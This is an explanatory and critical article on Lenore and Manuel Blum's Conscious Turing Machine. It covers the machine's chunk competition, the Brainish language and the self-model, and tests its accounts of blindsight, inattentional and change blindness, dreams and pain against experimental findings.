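# How Lenore and Manuel Blum's Conscious Turing Machine explains pain, free will, dreams and blindsight

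## How does the Conscious Turing Machine work, and how does it model the world and itself?

The Conscious Turing Machine (CTM) is a mathematical model of consciousness developed by Lenore and Manuel Blum, a married couple who are both computer scientists. They define a simple machine and argue that it would show much of what people report about being conscious. Manuel Blum received the Turing Award in 1995 for work on the foundations of computational complexity, and Lenore Blum has worked on cryptography and on computation with real numbers, according to Closer to Truth's *Blums’ Conscious Turing Machine*, a summary that she checked.

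The Conscious Turing Machine adapts an analogy from the cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars, who compared consciousness to a theatre. Actors perform on a lit stage while a huge audience of unconscious specialists watches from the dark, and the person is conscious of whatever happens on the stage. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective*, keep the stage and the audience but remove most of the other parts. Their stage has one actor, who reads out one script at a time. Signals from the senses go to members of the audience and reach the stage only through them. Baars's theatre also has a "central executive", or director, which the Blums leave out because the audience can do its work.

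The name refers to Alan Turing's minimal model of computation, which the Blums took as their example of how much a very simple definition can achieve. But the CTM is not a Turing machine. Its working parts are random-access machines, which can go directly to any item in memory instead of moving along a tape to reach it, as a Turing machine must.

The Blums offer "high-level" explanations rather than a model of the brain. The longer version of the 2022 paper, *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, defines this as "well above the level of neurons". The Blums trace which information goes where and check that route against psychology and neuroscience, without claiming which tissue carries the information. This test is fairly lenient, since many different mechanisms could fit the same broad outline.

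### One cycle

The machine has about 16.8 million processors (2 to the power 24), a number the Blums chose with the roughly ten million cortical columns of the human brain in mind. The processors do all the computing and remembering, and do it unconsciously. A clock drives the machine at about ten ticks a second.

At every tick, each processor enters one packet, called a chunk, into a competition. A chunk contains the processor's address, the time, a short piece of content called the gist, a weight, and some auxiliary information. A gist can be a question, an answer, a command or a scene, and it can combine a sight with a smell or a thought. The weight is a positive or negative number. Its size, called the intensity, shows how important the processor rates the gist, and its sign shows whether the gist is good or bad.

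The competition runs like a knockout tournament. Chunks compete in pairs, the winner of each pair moves up a level, and after 24 rounds one chunk reaches the stage. The stage is only a buffer that holds this chunk and broadcasts it to every processor at once. A new tournament starts at every tick while earlier ones are still running, so a new winner also arrives at every tick. Each processor stores the broadcast and spends some of its spare time on it, more if the intensity is high. A processor with something to contribute enters its reply in a later competition.

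In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum (2024) illustrate how the machine works with the example of a forgotten name. At a party, someone meets an acquaintance and cannot recall her name. One processor's urgent question about it wins the stage. Another processor supplies the information that the two met in a neuroscience class, and the broadcast of that information prompts a third to add that she is interested in consciousness. A fourth wrongly suggests that her name begins with S. Later a chunk with the letter T reaches the stage, and on the drive home a processor submits "Tina" with great certainty. The name comes to mind, but the person has no idea where it came from, because only the broadcasts were conscious and the searching happened inside processors.

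Processors also correct themselves, using a learning procedure called the Sleeping Experts Algorithm. It lowers the intensities a processor assigns if its chunk reached the stage but proved less valuable than one that didn't, and raises them if its chunk failed to reach the stage but proved more valuable than the one that did. So the processor that offered S will assign lower intensities, and the one that offered T will assign higher ones. The Blums leave the question of how a processor first arrives at a weight to a monograph written with their son Avrim Blum, which they have announced for 2026 with Cambridge University Press. The question matters because most of their explanations depend on one chunk having more weight than another.

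### The chance of reaching the stage

The Blums settle each match between chunks by a weighted coin toss, so the larger weight does not always win. If it did, and two chunks had enormous, almost equal weights, the machine would attend to the larger and never to the other for as long as the weights stayed the same. The Blums prove that a chunk reaches the stage with probability equal to its intensity divided by the sum of all the intensities in the competition.

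Take four processors that submit chunks with weights 6, −3, 1 and 2. The intensities are 6, 3, 1 and 2, which sum to 12. Let 6 meet −3 in the first round while 1 meets 2. The chunk with weight 6 wins its match with probability 6/9. It then moves up carrying the summed intensity of both contestants, 9, while the winner of the other match carries 3. In the final it wins with probability 9/12, and 6/9 times 9/12 is 6/12. A different seating changes the separate matches and leaves the product alone:

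| Weight | 6 meets −3, 1 meets 2 | 6 meets 1, −3 meets 2 | Chance of reaching the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6/9 × 9/12 | 6/7 × 7/12 | 6/12 |
| −3 | 3/9 × 9/12 | 3/5 × 5/12 | 3/12 |
| 1 | 1/3 × 3/12 | 1/7 × 7/12 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 2/3 × 3/12 | 2/5 × 5/12 | 2/12 |

Because each winner carries the summed intensity upward, a chunk's starting position does not affect its chance of reaching the stage, unlike a player's draw in a tennis tournament. If each winner carried only its own intensity, the chunk with weight 6 would reach the stage about 52% of the time under the first seating and 60% under the second. This independence from position matters for a machine (or a brain) whose processors have to stay where they are.

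The winning chunk also carries two totals for all the competitors: the total intensity, 12, and the sum of the signed weights, 6, which the Blums call the mood. Every processor can divide both by the number of competitors to get the average intensity and mood per chunk, which represent levels of excitement and cheerfulness.

The theorem also holds for a slightly wider family of rules, in which the machine runs each match on intensity plus *d* times mood, where *d* is a fixed number between −1 and +1 called the disposition. At *d* = 0, only intensity counts. At *d* = +1, the chunk with weight −3 scores zero and can never win, while the others reach the stage with chances of 12/18, 2/18 and 4/18. At *d* = −1, only the chunk with weight −3 can win. Blum and Blum call the machine manic at *d* = +1 and hopelessly depressed at *d* = −1. They suggest that only a reboot gets it out, which they compare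 to electroconvulsive therapy. The arithmetic is sound, but it is a conjecture that human mood disorders work by any such constant.

### How a task stops being conscious

A newborn CTM has no direct connections between processors, so every exchange has to go through the stage. Links form over time. In the 2022 account, if processor A broadcasts questions through the stage, processor B broadcasts answers, and A finds those answers useful often enough, a two-way link forms between them. They can then exchange chunks directly, which is faster and leaves the stage free. The Blums give the example of learning to ride a bicycle. At first the rider has to attend to nearly everything. Once the relevant processors are linked, riding is unconscious until they fail to handle an obstacle, and the problem then goes back to the stage.

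A recent revision of *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* drops the condition of usefulness. A link forms between any two processors whose chunks the stage broadcasts one tick apart. This rule is simpler, but it fits the bicycle example less well. A reply takes 24 ticks to climb the tree, so the broadcast directly after a question cannot be a reply to it. The processors that ask and answer will link only if both keep resubmitting their chunks and the two chunks happen to reach the stage in succession. The rule also links unrelated processors. The Blums include no way to delete a link, and processors ignore the ones that don't help.

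### Brainish, attention and awareness

Processors communicate in Brainish, a language the machine builds for itself. A Brainish word is a pair of numbers, a processor's address and a time, and its meaning is the chunk from that processor and time that the stage once broadcast. Because every processor stores every broadcast, they all share the same dictionary and can look up any word immediately. A gist is a short string of such words. The gist of a rose might combine a word for its red with words for its smell and the silkiness of its petals. Each of these words points to an older chunk, whose gist may contain still older words, and the chain ends at chunks with an empty gist. Two machines with different histories would have different Brainish.

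Paul Liang has been developing a computational framework for Brainish that draws on multimodal machine learning, which combines text, images and sound. Blum and Blum point out that it differs from the Brainish in their definition, which the CTM creates for itself, so even a successful version would not be a working CTM. They call the CTM "clearly buildable", but in their paper they reason from its definition and do not report running a program.

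The machine pays *conscious attention* to a chunk when all processors receive its broadcast simultaneously. In *inspection*, every processor reads the chunk and looks up the meaning of each word in its gist, all within a single tick. A processor must do this whenever the intensity of the broadcast exceeds a built-in threshold. Processors may then look up the words in those meanings, though not necessarily at the same time. *Conscious awareness* is conscious attention plus inspection, and it is the Blums' counterpart of subjective experience. They assume as an axiom that an experience accompanies inspection.

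By these definitions, consciousness depends on what happens inside the machine, not on how it behaves. A program that gave the same answers without a broadcast would have neither attention nor awareness in the Blums' sense.

The Blums' terms have changed from paper to paper. In the 2022 papers, "conscious awareness" means only the reception of a broadcast, which the Blums now call "conscious attention". Reading the newer meaning of "conscious awareness" into the 2022 papers makes their claims seem stronger than they were. The revision with the new rule for links also uses "value" instead of "weight" and "unpacking" instead of "inspection".

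### Sketches of the world, and the label SELF

The machine's stage holds only descriptions of the world. Parts of all the processors together build the Model-of-the-World, a collection of sketches of the machine and its surroundings. A sketch is a broadcast chunk that stands for something, such as an apple, a leg or a worry. Sketches are labeled with Brainish words such as RED, SWEET and SELF (in English translation). The machine plans an action by first trying it out on the sketches.

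At birth the model holds one empty blob, which represents both the machine and the world. When the infant machine runs low on fuel, it cries and its mother supplies more. When it turns out that the source of the fuel is separate from the machine, the model makes its first division, splitting the blob into two sketches and labeling one of them SELF.

The model then uses a test that the Blums call the "power of thought" to determine what else to label SELF. It moves its sketch of the left leg, which sends a command through a motor processor to the real leg, and the sensors report whether the leg moved. If the leg consistently moves, the model labels its sketch SELF. If the infant tries to move a rock by thought alone, the rock stays where it is and gets no label. The mother comes whenever the infant cries, so the model labels her SELF too. When she eventually fails to respond, the model removes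 the label.

Blum and Blum had given a compact form of this rule in 2022: a part belongs to the self if a broadcast thought leads immediately, consistently and repeatedly to the same action by that part. The rule is plausible, and it makes the self something the machine learns, sometimes wrongly. But the Blums don't set how many repetitions earn a part the label or how many failures remove it, so the rule doesn't settle whether a leg that has been numb for an hour should lose the label, as the mother did. The rule also works only for parts that move on command, and people count the back of their head as theirs even though they can't wiggle it by thinking about it.

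In the rubber-hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described in 1998, a person watches a rubber hand being stroked with a brush while a second brush strokes their own hidden hand in time with it. Many people come to feel that the rubber hand is their own, though they have not moved it or tried to. So in humans, something like the label SELF can attach through a match between sight and touch, without any test of control. The CTM could accommodate this with a processor that compares what the machine sees with what it feels on its skin, but the power of thought as the Blums describe it would not have predicted the illusion.

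### Disorders as wrong labels

If the sense of self consists of labels, faulty labels should produce a faulty sense of self, and the Blums interpret several human disorders this way. In phantom limb syndrome, a person still feels an amputated arm; in the CTM, the sketch of the missing arm has kept its label SELF. In body integrity dysphoria, a person wants to be rid of a healthy limb; in the CTM, the sketch of a working leg is labeled NOT-SELF. For Cotard's syndrome, in which people believe that they are dead, the Blums give two accounts in different places. In one, the machine's sketch of itself has the label DEAD. In the other, it lacks the labels SELF and FEEL. The first fault produces the false belief directly, while the second removes a feeling and leaves open how the belief would follow.

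The idea places the fault in the model of the body, which is why a leg can work perfectly and still seem foreign, and it treats conditions that look very different as one type of error. Beyond that, it mostly redescribes those conditions. Saying that the sketch of a leg is labeled NOT-SELF is close to saying, in the CTM's vocabulary, that the leg doesn't feel like one's own. An explanation would also cover why the label became wrong and stays wrong.

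The machine's learning rule creates a problem for the second point. The mother lost her SELF label because she sometimes failed to respond. An amputated arm never responds, so it should lose the label quickly by the same test. The rejected leg obeys every command, so it should regain the label. The rule therefore predicts that both disorders should cure themselves. To explain why they last, the Blums need a second fault that blocks the correction. They list candidates (bad sensors or gauges, damage to the competition or to the broadcast) but do not match any of them to a disorder. A missing SELF label alone also does not explain the wish for amputation, since the rock lacks the label too and the infant does not ask for it to be removed.

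The Blums would probably fill such gaps by adding processors. In their first paper, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2021), they write that they never had to change the basic model to account for any property of consciousness they wanted to explain, because "it suffices to invoke an appropriate LTM processor". (LTM, long-term memory, is their name for the collection of processors.) They consider this a strength of the model, and for a designer it is. But it also makes the model's fit with human disorders weaker evidence that people work this way, since a model that can take on a new processor for every disorder would have fitted a quite different list of disorders just as well.

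## How does it explain blindsight, overlooked gorillas, unnoticed changes and dreams?

The Blums explain three kinds of blindness, and dreaming, mostly with parts of the basic machine. A machine can miss something in plain sight because no chunk about it won the competition, or because the winning gist, which has to be short, left it out.

### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes enter the cortex, leaves people blind in part of their visual field. Some of them still respond to things there that they say they can't see. *Implicit Selective Attention*, a 2023 review, lists pointing, grasping and avoiding obstacles among the abilities that can survive. Blum and Blum give the example of someone who is asked to fetch an object from across a cluttered room. The person protests that they can't see, then fetches the object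 cautiously but well.

In the CTM, the eyes send signals to vision processors. The Blums suppose that in blindsight the chunks from these processors no longer reach the stage, so the machine is not conscious of seeing anything. But the vision processors are still linked to the processor that controls the legs, so the machine can steer around the furniture. The Blums mention two possible faults, a broken branch in the competition tree and weights that are too low to compete. A broken branch would shut out every visual chunk, but low weights would let one through now and then, so the machine would have occasional glimpses.

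For human evidence, the Blums cite *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate* (Ajina and Bridge, 2018), a study of 14 people who had damage to the primary visual cortex on one side, acquired in adulthood. Dots appeared in the blind region during one of two intervals, and the participants had to say which. Eight of them did better than chance. In brain scans of these eight, activity in hMT+, a cortical area that responds to motion, still rose and fell with activity in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes. The average correlation was 0.25, compared with −0.03 in the six people without blindsight.

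In the longer version of their 2022 paper, Blum and Blum treat this as a route around the damaged area and think the information probably goes on to the motor cortex. The last step is their guess, since Ajina and Bridge tested whether patients could detect dots, not how they walked. Researchers also disagree about the route. *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight to reveal the critical role of pulvinar* (2019) gives the main role to the pulvinar and the superior colliculus. Both structures' connections to hMT+ were intact in Ajina and Bridge's patients, with or without blindsight. The Blums' explanation works with either route, because it needs only some path that avoids the stage.

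The model fits the location of the damage less well. If a branch breaks, the vision processors still work normally but can't reach the stage, so the machine should steer and aim about as well as before. In people, the damage is where signals enter the cortex, and the vision that remains is poor. Of the eight people with blindsight, only four could tell horizontal from vertical motion. A closer analogy would be a machine that has lost most of its vision processors and receives a little input by another route. The Blums would then have to explain why the surviving processors can't get a chunk onto the stage.

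In the June 2025 version of *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, the Blums say that blindsight depends on "previously formed links". Links form only through broadcasts, so a machine whose vision had never reached the stage should have no blindsight, a consequence the Blums don't draw. But according to *Plasticity of Visual Pathways and Function in the Developing Brain*, children blind in half of their visual field since birth all show strong blindsight and move around a room almost as well as other children.

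The Blums could answer this in several ways. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* reports that people whose damage dates from childhood seem to be more aware of things in the blind field than people damaged as adults, so perhaps some of their visual chunks do reach the stage. These people also see normally in the other half of the field, and links formed through the good half might serve the blind half as well. The Blums could also change the definition slightly to give the machine a few links at birth. A harder case would be someone who had never consciously seen anything in either half of the field but still avoided obstacles by sight.

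In *Psychological Review* in 2021, the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, which patients are reluctant to report because it is so faint and unlike normal sight. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied in the same journal that this may account for some studies but not for the findings as a whole, because some patients have clearly lost more awareness than ability to respond. Two of Ajina and Bridge's eight patients reported some awareness of the moving dots, and one described "streaks or shadows". If Phillips is right, the fault in the CTM would have to be low weights, which allow glimpses, and there would be less for links to explain.

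### Overlooked gorillas

In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed 192 people a film of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white shirts and one in black. While the viewers counted one team's passes, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 46% of viewers overall missed the unexpected person, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. The gorilla was black, and 58% of viewers counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's.

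The Blums describe a CTM that is counting the white team's passes. The instruction reaches the stage and is broadcast, and the vision processors then give high intensities to gists about white shirts and very low ones to anything black, so a chunk about the black gorilla has little chance of reaching the stage. This accounts for the effect of shirt color.

The competition rule also allows a rough calculation that the Blums don't make. Suppose, for illustration, that the gorilla is visible for five seconds, the machine runs at ten ticks a second, and chunks about the gorilla have a 1% chance of winning each tick, independent of the other ticks. The chance that none of them wins in 50 ticks is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%, so the machine has about a 39% chance of seeing the gorilla at least once.

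The same calculation also works backwards, giving the share of ticks that would produce a known share of people noticing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) provides a second pair of figures. Participants counted how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of a display while an unexpected black or white shape crossed it for five seconds.

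| Experiment | Color of the unexpected object | Noticed it | Share of ticks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simons and Chabris | same as the counted team | 58% | 1.7% |
| Simons and Chabris | same as the other team | 27% | 0.6% |
| Nartker and colleagues | same as the counted squares | 71% | 2.5% |
| Nartker and colleagues | same as the other squares | 13% | 0.3% |

These shares are small, but a chunk that wins even 1% of ticks has about 168,000 times the average intensity of the 16.8 million chunks. So the machine can't ignore black objects if it is to notice gorillas as often as people do. The longer 2022 paper allows their intensity to be "possibly zero", and at zero no viewer would see the gorilla. The Blums' mechanism correctly predicts the direction of the color effect but not its size, because they give no rule for setting the intensities.

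The calculation also makes noticing something depend heavily on how long it is visible. In another of Nartker and colleagues' experiments, a red line appeared for a fifth of a second, or two ticks, and 71% of people noticed it. To match that result, the line would have needed a nearly 50% chance of winning each tick while it was visible, unless a processor kept submitting chunks about it after it had gone.

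The Blums also cite simulations by Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which spontaneous brain activity can block signals from the senses. They consider this roughly equivalent to lowering the intensity of chunks about black objects. But in the simulations, a network that is already active keeps other signals out, whereas the CTM's stage is free again at every tick, so only the weights can keep chunks about the gorilla off it.

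Nartker and colleagues question whether people who miss the object are blind to it. Across five experiments with more than 25,000 people, they asked the standard question, whether the person had noticed anything unusual, and then asked about the object itself. In the experiment with the red line, 29% said they had noticed nothing. When this group had to guess which side the line had been on, 64% were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. A larger repeat of the experiment found the same tendency even among the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing.

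The researchers also showed some people no extra object. In the last experiment, 7% of these people said they had noticed one, while 29% of the people shown an extra object said they had not. People with no bias toward either answer would make the two errors about equally often, so participants seem to be cautious about saying yes. These group results can't show which individuals saw something.

The CTM allows for correct guesses without conscious seeing. Each processor stores the chunks it submits, including those that lose the competition for the stage. When the question "left or right?" reaches the stage, a vision processor can look up its losing chunk and submit an answer. The earlier question about noticing concerned what was conscious at the time, and nothing about the line had been broadcast.

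Nartker and colleagues favor treating awareness as a matter of degree, and they consider their results consistent with people having seen the object faintly. The CTM can accommodate this too, since a chunk can win for one tick or twenty, with a low weight or a high one. To choose between the two readings, the Blums would have to specify how many broadcasts, and of what weight, make a person report noticing the object. Until they do, the experiments count against a simple version of their account, in which information about the gorilla is never broadcast, but not against the CTM itself.

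### Unnoticed changes

People also overlook large changes in a scene, which psychologists call change blindness. The Blums' example is *Whodunnit*, a short 2008 film in which a detective questions suspects in a mansion. Viewers tend to miss that, between the opening shot and the last, a white trench coat replaces a dark one, a suit of armor replaces a bear, and the dead man's clothes change.

The Blums offer two reasons why a CTM would miss it too. The film cuts away to one suspect at a time, so the machine never sees anything being swapped. The same gist also fits both the beginning and the end: the living room of a mansion with a detective, a butler, a maid, some others and an apparently dead man on the floor. In a note to the 2025 version, the Blums say their explanation is almost identical to one the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe gave in 1998, which they hadn't known about. The CTM adds a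 reason for the missing detail, which is that a gist has to be short enough to pass through the competition. The 2025 version limits it to 20 Brainish words.

Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark published an experiment in 1997 that is a good test of the Blums' explanation. They alternated two versions of a photograph, with a brief blank in between, until the viewer found the difference. They had already asked other people to describe the scenes, and they classed things that most of these people mentioned as central and things that nobody mentioned as marginal. Viewers took just under five seconds on average to find central changes and about eleven to find marginal ones. The Blums should expect this result, because a short verbal description is about as close as an experimenter can get to a gist.

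However, when Rensink and colleagues removed the blank, viewers found the changes in about a second. The descriptions of the scenes were the same as before, so a shared gist can't be enough to cause change blindness. A blank, a cut or something similar must also hide the moment of change. The longer 2022 paper calls the shared gist the more important reason, but this result suggests that the cuts matter at least as much.

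Noticing a change also requires a comparison. The Blums quote a 2011 review by Melinda Jensen and colleagues, who say that people need adequate representations of the scene before and after, "as well as a comparison". Stephen Mitroff, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin showed in 2004 that the comparison can fail even when people have stored the details. People who had missed a change to one object in a group could still pick out, more often than by chance, both the original object and the one that replaced it.

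A CTM could do this as well, because its processors keep chunks that never reached the stage. But its blindness would then arise because no processor had compared two stored chunks, and the Blums' explanation doesn't cover that case. They would need to explain when processors make such comparisons.

The Blums use the same limit on gists to explain why people feel that they see a whole scene in detail. In their example, a gist of a Japanese garden mentions a brook, a path, a bridge and trees. It contains far less than a 12-megapixel photograph, yet it seems to the machine like the whole view, which the Blums attribute to how suggestive a gist is. This explains how so little information can be enough, but not why the machine fails to notice that the rest is missing.

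One possible answer is that the machine can always get more detail. When it needs detail about the bridge, a vision processor supplies it, so the machine never encounters a gap. Speed is a difficulty, though, because a chunk takes 2.4 seconds to climb the tree, much longer than a person needs to glance at a bridge. The Blums point out that a tree in which eight chunks meet at each junction would cut the time to 0.8 seconds, which they think is closer to the brain.

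### Sleep and dreams

The Blums add a Sleep processor, which tracks the time, the machine's habits and its need for rest. When the machine needs sleep, this processor submits chunks with an empty gist and a weight well above that of all other chunks combined. The stage then mostly broadcasts nothing, and the machine is unconscious or nearly so. The Sleep processor also weakens or blocks signals from the senses and blocks commands to the limbs.

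Since the competition is a lottery, the Sleep processor cannot shut out other chunks completely. If its chunk has 99 times the intensity of all the others together, it wins 99% of ticks, and some other chunk wins about once every ten seconds. A very loud noise or a severe pain can wake the machine by producing a chunk with an even higher intensity. Human sleepers likewise ignore most sounds but not all. The Blums add that a sleeping CTM can still carry out tasks through its links, as it does in blindsight.

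As the need for sleep declines, the Sleep processor lowers its weight, so other chunks begin to reach the stage. A processor the Blums call the Dream Creator submits the beginnings of ideas, usually drawn from the machine's recent activities and worries. The other processors receive them and compete to respond, the Dream Creator responds in turn, and this exchange is the dream. The machine wakes when the Sleep processor stops blocking its senses and limbs.

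The Blums say dreams seem real because they consist of the same kind of gists as waking life. One processor extracts any speech from a broadcast gist and sends it to where heard speech arrives, and others do the same with images and touch. The Dream Creator can use the Model-of-the-World to work out what happens next in the dream.

The Blums support this with a 2013 study by Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues, which they know through a book on dreams by Antonio Zadra and Robert Stickgold. The Blums report that the same pattern of brain activity occurs when a person sees a face, remembers it or dreams of it. Horikawa's team repeatedly woke three people in a brain scanner and asked what they had been seeing. A program trained on brain activity from looking at pictures could then tell, better than chance, what kinds of things had appeared in the dreams. This is good evidence that dreaming and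 seeing involve some of the same patterns of brain activity, although the study was very small and the program was far from able to reconstruct whole dreams.

The timing of these dreams is a problem for the Blums' account. Horikawa's team woke people just after they had fallen asleep, when the need for sleep is greatest. A CTM should be least conscious then, because its dreams begin only after that need has declined. The Blums also compare the machine's dreamless state to slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep. (REM sleep is the stage with rapid eye movements, in which people report the most vivid dreams.) But in a study published in 2017, Francesca Siclari and colleagues found that people reported a dream with some content after about a third of awakenings from non-REM sleep, compared with about three quarters from REM sleep.

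The Blums could deal with this by letting the Sleep processor's weight rise and fall during the night, so that dreams could occur in any stage when the weight was low. They already acknowledge that human sleep alternates between REM and non-REM several times, which would not happen if the weight simply followed a declining need for sleep. This change would be easy to make, but the model would no longer link the need for sleep to the absence of dreams.

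Dreamers rarely object when something impossible happens. The Blums say this is because the parts of the Model-of-the-World that check for inconsistencies get no input from the environment during a dream, so the machine can fly in its dreams. This seems incomplete, because a machine with a memory of never having flown wouldn't need new input to recognize that flying is odd. The competition could also help explain it. The checkers may detect the problem and submit a chunk about it, but because the Sleep processor still takes many of the ticks, that chunk may not reach the stage before the dream has moved on.

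The strangeness of dreams is harder to explain by the competition. The Blums quote Zadra and Stickgold's observation that REM sleep activates weak and unexpected associations more strongly than normal ones. In the CTM, a heavy chunk from the Sleep processor reduces every other chunk's chance of winning by the same factor, so strong associations keep the same advantage over weak ones that they have during the day. To make dreams bizarre, the Dream Creator or some other processor would have to assign weights differently at night, and the Blums don't say how.

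## What is supposed to make the machine feel conscious, and feel pain?

The explanations of blindness and dreams cover which information reaches the stage, but not why a broadcast should feel like anything to the machine. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness in 1995. Blum and Blum restated it in 2021 as a task for engineers, in which the easy problem is to make a robot that simulates feelings and the hard problem is to make one that has them. They concentrated on pain and pleasure, which they found especially mystifying.

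### A machine that describes itself as conscious

In the 2022 account, the Model-of-the-World contains a sketch of the machine itself. When broadcasts show the machine thinking about its own consciousness, the model labels this sketch CONSCIOUS, and the stage broadcasts that view to every processor. Blum and Blum say that no single processor feels anything, since each is only a machine running algorithms. They propose that the machine as a whole feels conscious, partly because its model describes it that way and all the processors receive the description. They compare this to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, in which the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention and concludes from that model that it is aware.

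The proposal explains why a machine that consults its model and finds the label would claim to be conscious, but it is harder to see how a label could produce a feeling. An office network could send every computer a diagram of the network with the label "conscious", and nobody would think the network felt anything.

The Blums answer that Brainish gists are much richer than English labels, and they cite dreams as evidence of how convincing gists can be. But people who dream are already conscious. Dreams are good evidence that a conscious brain can produce experiences without input, but this is a weaker claim than saying that gists would produce experiences in a machine.

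In 2021, the Blums wrote that they could prove nothing mathematically about the feeling of consciousness because they had no definition of it. In 2022, they argued only that the machine has "the feeling it is conscious, not that it is conscious".

### Two axioms

The June 2025 version of *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* keeps the label and adds two axioms. Under axiom A1, when all processors receive a chunk simultaneously, this evokes a unitary experience. Under axiom A2, inspecting the chunk evokes a unique subjective experience. The chunk's weight, adjusted for the total intensity and mood of all the competing chunks, sets how intense and how good or bad the experience is. If the gist contains words, the experience is a fusion of the experiences that the words' meanings evoke. If the gist is empty, the experience is "primal", and the Blums do not describe it further.

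Blum and Blum then state a theorem that when the machine becomes consciously aware of a chunk, this evokes a unique, unitary subjective experience. Their two-sentence proof defines conscious awareness as reception plus inspection, then uses A1 to supply a unitary experience for the reception and A2 to supply a unique subjective one for the inspection. The theorem therefore only restates the axioms, and it also requires assuming that the experiences in A1 and A2 are the same one. The theorem about the competition, by contrast, shows that a chunk's starting position makes no difference, which is not obvious from the rule for a single match.

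A chunk whose gist describes the machine as SELF and CONSCIOUS reaches the stage, and all processors inspect it. Given A2, the machine therefore feels itself to be conscious.

A2 also makes every experience unique, because no two chunks share both an address and a time. A toothache at noon and the same toothache a tick later are different experiences, and nothing in the theory makes them more alike than a toothache and the taste of an apple. The Blums acknowledge that they have not yet defined a measure of similarity.

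### The first breath

The Blums use the story of a newborn machine's first breath to show how it could acquire a word for pain. One of its built-in gauges, a processor that monitors oxygen levels, detects too little oxygen. It submits chunks with a negative weight that steadily grows in magnitude, and in the simplest case their gist is empty. At first these chunks have little chance of winning. If all the other chunks have a total intensity of 1,000, for example, the gauge wins 1% of competitions with a weight of −10, 50% with −1,000 and 91% with −10,000.

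Two rules built into every processor now take effect. When the stage broadcasts a negative chunk, each processor must spend the time it gives the chunk trying to make its weight less negative. Above the threshold for inspection, the processor must give the problem all its time, even if it neglects essential tasks. The newborn's processors have no information about what would help, so the ones that control the body try anything. The infant flails its arms and legs, empties its bladder and bowels, and screams. The scream opens the lungs, air comes in, and the gauge's weight gradually returns to normal.

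A pointer to the gauge's broadcast becomes the machine's first Brainish word for PAIN. The machine can combine this with its word for the original blob in its model to form a phrase meaning "the blob is in pain". The processor that controls the voice learns that its signal worked and submits its own chunk, which gives the machine a word for CRY.

The story shows how the word PAIN could get a meaning without a dictionary, since it refers to an event in which the whole machine struggled to change something. The story works less well as a description of infancy. The infant couldn't learn from one breath that crying helped, because its legs were flailing at the same moment. Human newborns also don't learn to breathe by trial and error. The brainstem controls breathing, and fetuses make breathing movements for months before birth.

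### Hunger, relief and a skinned knee

Hunger works the same way, with a fuel gauge in place of the oxygen gauge. The infant cries because crying worked before. The gauge's chunk provides a word for the pain of hunger, and the model eventually labels the mother, who supplies the fuel, as someone who relieves that pain and provides pleasure.

As the fuel comes in, the gauge's weight rises from −4 to −2 and onward. Blum and Blum say their account agrees with that of the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who holds that moving away from a healthy balance feels bad and returning toward it feels good. Axiom A2 doesn't fit this well, because it ties the experience to the chunk's weight, so a chunk with weight −2 should feel like milder pain, not pleasure. In another passage the Blums mention a positively weighted broadcast about the mother, but they don't say which processor sets that weight or why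 it rises above zero. If relief itself is supposed to be pleasant, the axiom should tie the experience to the change in weight.

The machine treats pain and pleasure differently. A strongly negative chunk forces the processors to work on it, while a strongly positive one leaves them free to work on anything. In 2021, Blum and Blum added that a child learns to counter pain with pleasure, and so will suckle when something other than hunger hurts, but doesn't normally seek pain to counter pleasure.

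Later pains build on earlier ones. When a toddler CTM first skins its knee, its model may contain a sketch of the bloody knee with the labels SELF and PAIN. Once the machine becomes consciously aware of this sketch, it feels a fusion of its earlier pains and gains a more specific word for the pain of a skinned knee. Taken literally, this means the skinned knee feels partly like suffocation or hunger, depending on which older word the gist contains, though human pains aren't obviously made up of earlier pains in this way.

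### The earlier account of pain

In chapter 4 of their 2021 paper, Blum and Blum tried to explain pain without these axioms, mainly by its effects on the rest of the machine. Extreme pain takes over the stage, so hardly any other chunk can win the competition to get there. Sudden extreme pain, such as that of tearing a ligament, also interrupts every processor, which must put its work aside and attend to the cause, whereas it could ignore an ordinary broadcast. Milder or chronic pain makes it harder for other chunks to win. The Blums add that fear increases pain, and that the two can alternate in a vicious cycle.

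For chronic pain, the Blums cite a 2014 study by Ayres and Smith, in which people with mild pain that had lasted at least six months did worse on tests of learning than people without pain. One would expect this from the model, because a pain with a tenth of the total intensity takes up a tenth of all broadcasts, day after day.

This account explains why pain is so distracting, but not why it hurts. According to the same paper, extreme pleasure takes over the stage too. Pain differs in that the machine is forced to try to get rid of it. In a note to the 2025 version, Blum and Blum suggest that this effort could be painful because it pulls every processor away from its other work. The idea is interesting because it connects suffering to something that happens in the machine, but they would have to explain why an absorbing emergency isn't always painful.

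### How disposition changes pain

How much of the machine's attention a pain gets also depends on the disposition *d*, since a chunk competes with a strength of intensity plus *d* times weight. Take a pain with weight −900 and a set of positive chunks whose weights add up to 100:

| Disposition *d* | Strength of the pain | Strength of the positive chunks | Pain's share of broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
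| −1 | 1,800 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 180 | 180 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

Blum and Blum think the best disposition in real life is about 0.2, at which the machine is somewhat cheerful but still notices serious pain. Disposition changes only how often the pain reaches the stage. Whenever the pain gets there, its weight is still −900, so the processors respond with the same urgency at any disposition.

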